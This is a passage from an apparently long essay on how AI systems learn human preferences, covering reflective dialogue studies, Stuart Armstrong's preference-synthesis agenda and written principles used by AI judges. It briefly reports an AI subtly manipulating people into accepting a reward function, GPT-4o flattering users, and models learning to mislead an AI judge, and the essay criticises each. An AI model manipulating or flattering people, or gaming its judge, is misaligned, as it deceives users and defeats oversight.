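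They also used data from 60 people who had moved through a grid in which each of three colours could be safe or lose them points. The experimenters had told some of them that a learner would watch and that they would earn a bonus if the learner did well. For these people, the robot that assumed they were teaching identified the safe colours slightly less often than the robot that didn't, though the difference wasn't significant. One likely reason is that people differ, since only 70% of these people fitted the teaching model better than the ordinary one, but in simulations this variation explained only part of the problem.

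A model that predicts people's behaviour better can be worse at identifying what they want. Milli and Dragan's example can be restated as a café with nine customers. Three love coffee, of whom two order coffee and one orders water. Six love tea, of whom four order tea and two order water. A correct model has each group ordering water a third of the time. But if a learner using this model assumes that the groups are equally common, an order of water tells it nothing about which drink the customer loves, although two of the three water drinkers love tea. A model in which tea lovers order water two-thirds of the time predicts orders worse, but with it the learner correctly infers that two-thirds of water drinkers love tea, because the model's error happens to cancel the learner's mistake about how common the groups are.

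All of these robots assume that the person knows the reward and that it stays the same. They therefore have little reason to question someone who says they want money, and they cannot represent someone like Bob, whose reward function changes.

### Reflection before recording

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) starts from the view that people often form their preferences while answering, so a system should help them think first. In its method, Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, a person names a value, such as respect, then sees several varied examples of an agent's behaviour and explains whether each one shows that value. A language model then suggests which features the person seems to be using and which others they could consider.

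The person responds to these suggestions and can revise their earlier explanations. Next, the system asks about the example whose classification is most uncertain. Uncertainty is 1 minus the gap between the probabilities of the two labels, so an example rated 55% likely to be respectful and 45% likely to be disrespectful has an uncertainty of 0.9. Finally, a language model serves as the person's own reward model, using the whole conversation to judge new behaviour.

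In one study, 21 people from the University of Waterloo judged whether an agent picking apples near others was behaving respectfully. In another, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should put at risk in an unavoidable accident. Blair and colleagues compared their method with a version that had no reflective dialogue and with small neural networks trained on people's labels.

| Correct predictions | Respect among apple pickers | Driving dilemmas |
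|---|---|---|
| With reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Without reflective dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| A network for each person, 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
| One network for everyone, 30 labels per person | 48% | 77% |

The figures for respect give equal weight to respectful and disrespectful cases, so guessing would score 50%. The dialogue improved predictions in both studies, although the evidence is weaker for the driving dilemmas (p = 0.05) than for respect (p = 0.002). It needed only four examples per person in the first study and six in the second. But on the driving dilemmas, where people agreed more, networks trained on 30 labels did considerably better. The dialogue seems most useful when people disagree and will answer only a few questions.

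These results don't show whether reflection reveals a preference or produces one, because participants labelled the test cases after the dialogue. Suppose someone first thinks that respect means staying in one's own orchard. The system asks whether collecting rubbish matters too, and the person decides that it does. Both their later labels and the conversation the reward model learns from will reflect this decision. The model's predictions could therefore improve even if the person had never cared about rubbish before.

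The interviews suggest that something like this happened to some participants. Several reconsidered their definition of respect after seeing the system's suggestions, while at least one kept their original view. Blair and colleagues take this as evidence that reflective dialogue is valuable. That is reasonable if the suggestions reminded people of something they already cared about, but less so if people would have adopted whatever the system mentioned.

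Researchers could test this by randomly giving people different suggestions. If one group heard about rubbish and another about keeping a distance, and both later settled on similar definitions, the dialogue would probably have helped them express something they already valued. If each group kept the definition the system suggested, the questions would have shaped much of the preference. A constructed preference can still be worth following, especially if the person endorses it weeks later and knows where it came from. But whoever writes the suggestions then has considerable influence over the reward.

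### A reward built from partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9" accepts that somebody has to construct the reward and tries to specify how. The podcast episode *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (Future of Life Institute, 2019) describes the approach as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI does most of the inferring, while people supply the assumptions and the process for synthesizing preferences.

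The process starts with partial preferences. In each one, a person compares two situations that differ in one respect in their mental picture of the world, as when they wish they were rich rather than poor. Armstrong looks for these preferences in people's thoughts as well as their behaviour, because behaviour alone can't identify a reward function. He acknowledges that counting these thoughts as preferences is a normative assumption.

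Most people have only a few such thoughts at any moment, so the AI collects more by asking short hypothetical questions. Armstrong wants to avoid long scenarios because they could create preferences instead of revealing existing ones. The AI also has to work out what the person's concepts refer to, so it can recognise what counts as "rich" in unfamiliar circumstances.

The AI then groups similar preferences, extends them to situations the person hasn't considered, weights them by how strongly the person holds them, and adds them up. It gives less weight to preferences about extreme situations. Finally, it adjusts the weights to reflect the person's preferences about their own preferences, such as a wish to be more generous. The person can also have views about the synthesis itself, for example that simple principles should count for more.

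Suppose the person with too many invitations gives company a weight of 3 and rest a weight of 2. Going out provides only company and staying in provides only rest, so the assistant accepts. But the person also wishes they cared less about missing out. The assistant declines if this wish halves the weight of company to 1.5, but still accepts if the wish reduces it by a quarter, to 2.25. The person may have no view about which reduction is right, in which case the outcome depends on the rule of synthesis.

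Readers of the agenda raised this kind of difficulty when Armstrong published it. One argued that once designers have chosen a procedure and a model of the person, there are no "actual preferences" left to check the result against. Armstrong agreed and said this was one reason he spoke of constructing a person's reward function rather than learning it. He also says the method rests on a few arbitrary choices.

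He argues that these choices may not matter much. If most of a person's preferences count against a world of total loneliness, any reasonable way of combining them should rule it out. This is fairly convincing for disasters that nearly all of someone's preferences count against, but it doesn't help with the invitations, where two reasonable rules give opposite answers. An assistant will probably face many more decisions like that than decisions between ordinary life and catastrophe.

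Another reader doubted that the AI could extend partial preferences as the agenda requires. Someone may value conscious happiness without knowing which physical systems are conscious, and standard machine learning can't determine this. Armstrong replied that this problem belongs to the earlier step of working out what people's concepts refer to, but he agreed that machine learning couldn't yet solve it. A third criticism was that the agenda has too many hand-designed parts. In image recognition, large models trained on a lot of data eventually outperformed hand-designed features, and the same could happen here. But a large model would still need some normative assumption to select one reward function from the many that fit the person.

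Armstrong once tried to combine his own opinions of films by hand. He expected to rank *Revenge of the Sith* higher, because he thought it was a decent film, but it kept losing direct comparisons with films that weren't Star Wars prequels. Although he knew the method well, he also marked a couple of pairs as roughly equal mainly because he couldn't compare them, and so recorded gaps in his preferences as ties.

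People might also reject the finished reward function because a machine imposed it on them. Armstrong suggests involving them in its construction. He adds that if the function seemed safe enough, we might want the AI to subtly manipulate people into accepting it. A reader objected that people who discovered this would trust the AI less, and that it would be better to let them change the function. The objection seems right. Also, if the AI is allowed to influence people until they agree with the result, their agreement is no longer evidence that the synthesis worked.

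### Principles in place of ratings

Developers now also write down how they want their models to behave, as Anthropic does in the constitution that guides Claude's later training. In its first post about the GPT-4o update, OpenAI presents its Model Spec, a public document of principles and instructions, as the starting point for shaping its models' behaviour.

During training, an AI judge can use written principles of this kind to compare answers in place of an annotator. In the same post, OpenAI explained that it also used signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to teach its models to apply the principles. Having written principles did not stop the updated GPT-4o from flattering its users.

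If a user thinks that the capital of Australia is Sydney, a judge that knows better can easily apply the principle "be honest without being needlessly harsh" and prefer the answer that names Canberra, even if most annotators would have enjoyed the other answer more. This is an advantage over ratings, at least where the principle's wording is clear and the judge knows the facts.

Suppose a user describes a quarrel with their sister. One answer supports the user, and the other says they owe her an apology. To apply the principle, the judge has to decide whether the criticism is needless. The principle's wording doesn't settle this, so the judge relies on what it learned in its own training, which may have included the choices of annotators who liked being told they were right. In that case, human ratings still influence the result, but their influence is indirect and harder to trace.

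The principle is also a statement by whoever wrote it. Unlike an annotator who spends a few seconds on each comparison, its writers can take months, consult people who disagree with them, and give reasons, which Tan and colleagues found missing from preference data. The system also can't flatter the writers into changing a finished text, but it can learn to write answers that mislead the judge.

However, a text concentrates errors. If a thousand annotators understand "harsh" in different ways, some of their differences cancel out, but one AI judge that misunderstands the word can make the same mistake in every comparison. A small group of authors can also share assumptions that many users would reject. Premise 8 then depends on how the authors settled their disagreements and whom they consulted.

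The company has the authority to decide how its product should behave, but its text can still be mistaken, just as the diner's order could be. If a principle led to terrible advice in a case the company hadn't foreseen, the company would presumably correct it.

It therefore makes sense to read written principles as Alice's robot reads her reward function, as good evidence about the cases their writers considered and weaker evidence about the rest. Developers could give the same text to several people and several models, and compare their verdicts on cases the writers never discussed. Disagreement would show that the text doesn't settle a case, while agreement on a verdict the writers reject would show that the wording doesn't convey what they meant.
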